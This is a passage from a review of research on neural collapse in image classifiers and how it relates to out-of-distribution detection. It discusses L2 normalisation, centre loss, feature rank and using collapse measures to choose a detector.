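Researchers disagree about what Haas, Yolland and Rabus found in 2023 when they applied this rescaling, known as L2 normalisation, to a network's features. Harun and colleagues say the three found that it induces collapse and makes unfamiliar inputs easier to separate from familiar ones. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, say the 2023 study found collapse harmful and L2 normalisation a partial remedy. The study's title fits Harun's account, since it links neural collapse and L2 normalisation with "improved out-of-distribution detection".

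The experiment by Harun and colleagues also suggests that stronger collapse helps detection. Adding L2 normalisation to the projector lowered NC1 from 0.579 to 0.393 and detection error from 68.9% to 65.1%. But flower photographs account for about two-thirds of the average gain, and detection of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes got worse.

When L2 normalisation is part of the network during training, it changes which features the network learns and can therefore make them collapse. Mahalanobis++ rescales the features only after training, so it can't change how far the network has collapsed, yet it produced the largest gain in Kim and Yoon's comparison. L2 normalisation can therefore improve detection without causing additional collapse.

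### When compact classes hurt

NC1 describes only familiar inputs, but detection also depends on where the network places unfamiliar ones. Suppose cats, a training class, lie within 0.5 of their centre and unfamiliar horses lie 0.6 away, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. If further training shrinks all these distances to a fifth, cats lie within 0.1 and horses at 0.12, and a threshold of 0.1 works just as well. If training instead makes the cats just as compact but pulls the horses in to 0.08, that threshold accepts all the horses.

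Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports a case in which compact features seemed to make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without centre loss, which penalises the distance between each feature vector and its class centre. The unfamiliar inputs were house numbers, images from 50 other classes, and pure noise. The detector combined a Mahalanobis distance with two other cues, and Ray trained it partly on house numbers and noise.

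Centre loss raised the ratio of the distance between classes to the scatter within them from 2.5 to 7.5. Classification accuracy rose slightly, from 93.1% to 93.4%, but average AUROC fell from 94.8% to 93.7%.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. Ray ran the version with centre loss five times, getting AUROCs between 92.1% and 94.5%, but ran the version without it only once. The standard deviation over the five runs was 0.85 points, so two runs of the same version would typically differ by about 1.2 points, roughly the size of the reported effect. Ray suggests that compact clusters squeeze the space between classes or make the covariance hard to invert, but the experiment doesn't test either explanation. The experiment does show that a network can form much tighter classes without getting better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

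Yang, Kar and colleagues studied the narrower case of networks trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. All tissue slides look like microscope images, so that look doesn't help tell one class from another. Training therefore doesn't push the network to represent it, and weight decay discourages features that don't help with the labels. A photograph of a shoe may then land near a tissue class because the network doesn't represent what obviously distinguishes it from a slide.

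The effective rank, exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), measures how many directions the features use, where p_i is the share of the total variance in direction i. Five equally varied directions give an effective rank of 5. In six of the eight datasets, a ResNet-50 with 2,048 feature dimensions had an effective rank roughly equal to the number of classes. The exceptions were the datasets of rock and rubbish photographs, which vary a lot within each class.

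Yang, Kar and colleagues' theorems show that detectors based on distances or class scores fail if unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones within the space of the class centres and both have little length outside it. Collapse on the training images guarantees neither condition, because it describes only those images. The researchers' measurements suggest that unfamiliar images usually remain partly distinguishable from familiar ones. In 28 of 30 tests on the six low-rank datasets, unfamiliar images had more length outside the class space, which is the kind of difference that NECO measures.

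To restore the missing directions, they used DINOv2, a model that learned from a wide range of images without labels. They removed the directions that separate the classes from DINOv2's features and trained the network to imitate what remained. For images from other domains, this lowered FPR95 by 11.6 percentage points with a Mahalanobis detector and by 12.9 with a nearest-neighbour detector. DINOv2's own features gave an FPR95 of only 1.1% on such images, but 81.2% on unseen classes from the same domain as the training data. A detector needs features that separate the training classes as well as features that reveal a change of domain.

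The final features can also omit differences that any person would notice. Suppose a network is trained to separate red triangles from blue ones. Colour is enough for this task, so the network may ignore shape and place a red square exactly on the centre for red triangles. The square then has the same distance, angle and length as a familiar red triangle, and no score computed from the final features can distinguish the two.

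Features from earlier layers may still contain the shape. Ray combined features from an early and a late stage of the network, and average AUROC fell from 93.7% to 92.7% when the detector used only the late stage. That comparison also used a single run of each version.

### Can collapse measures choose the detector?

No detector is best in every setting, so *A Systematic Analysis* uses collapse measures to study which detector suits a given network. It covers convolutional networks and vision transformers, with several training methods and four training datasets. It groups the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far by their similarity to the training images, measured with features from the image-and-text model CLIP.

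The ranking of detectors depended on the network and on how far the unfamiliar images were from the training data. In convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on nearby images, and geometric scores did relatively better on more distant ones. In fine-tuned transformers, the best detectors mostly measured how much of a feature vector lay outside the main directions of the training features.

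These rankings varied with the degree of collapse. Scores based on class prototypes and decision boundaries did better in networks that were more collapsed and whose head aligned better with the class centres. Scores based on gradients or on the shape of the feature distribution did better in less collapsed networks. Differences in collapse correlated with differences in ranking at 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the training method, and some relation remained after controlling for classification performance.

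The paper then tests whether someone could pick detectors from these measures alone.

1. For each of many VGG-13 networks, compute eight measures of NC1, NC2 and NC3 on the training data.
2. Record which detectors were statistically indistinguishable from the best one for that network.
3. For each detector, train a logistic regression that predicts from the eight measures whether it belongs to this top group.
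4. Apply the regressions to ResNet-18 networks, and shortlist every detector with a predicted probability of at least 50%.

The paper scores a shortlist by the performance gap between the best detector on it and the best one available. This gap was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector applied to every network. Making the shortlist for a new network required no unfamiliar images, which is a practical advantage because nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar inputs a system will meet.

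However, the comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the best detector on it. If the shortlist contains five detectors, a user without unfamiliar test images still has to choose one of them. The method also standardises the collapse measures within each architecture, so someone with a single new network would need others of the same type for comparison. Collapse measures can therefore narrow down the choice of detector, but they don't show how well the chosen one will work on the inputs a system receives in use.
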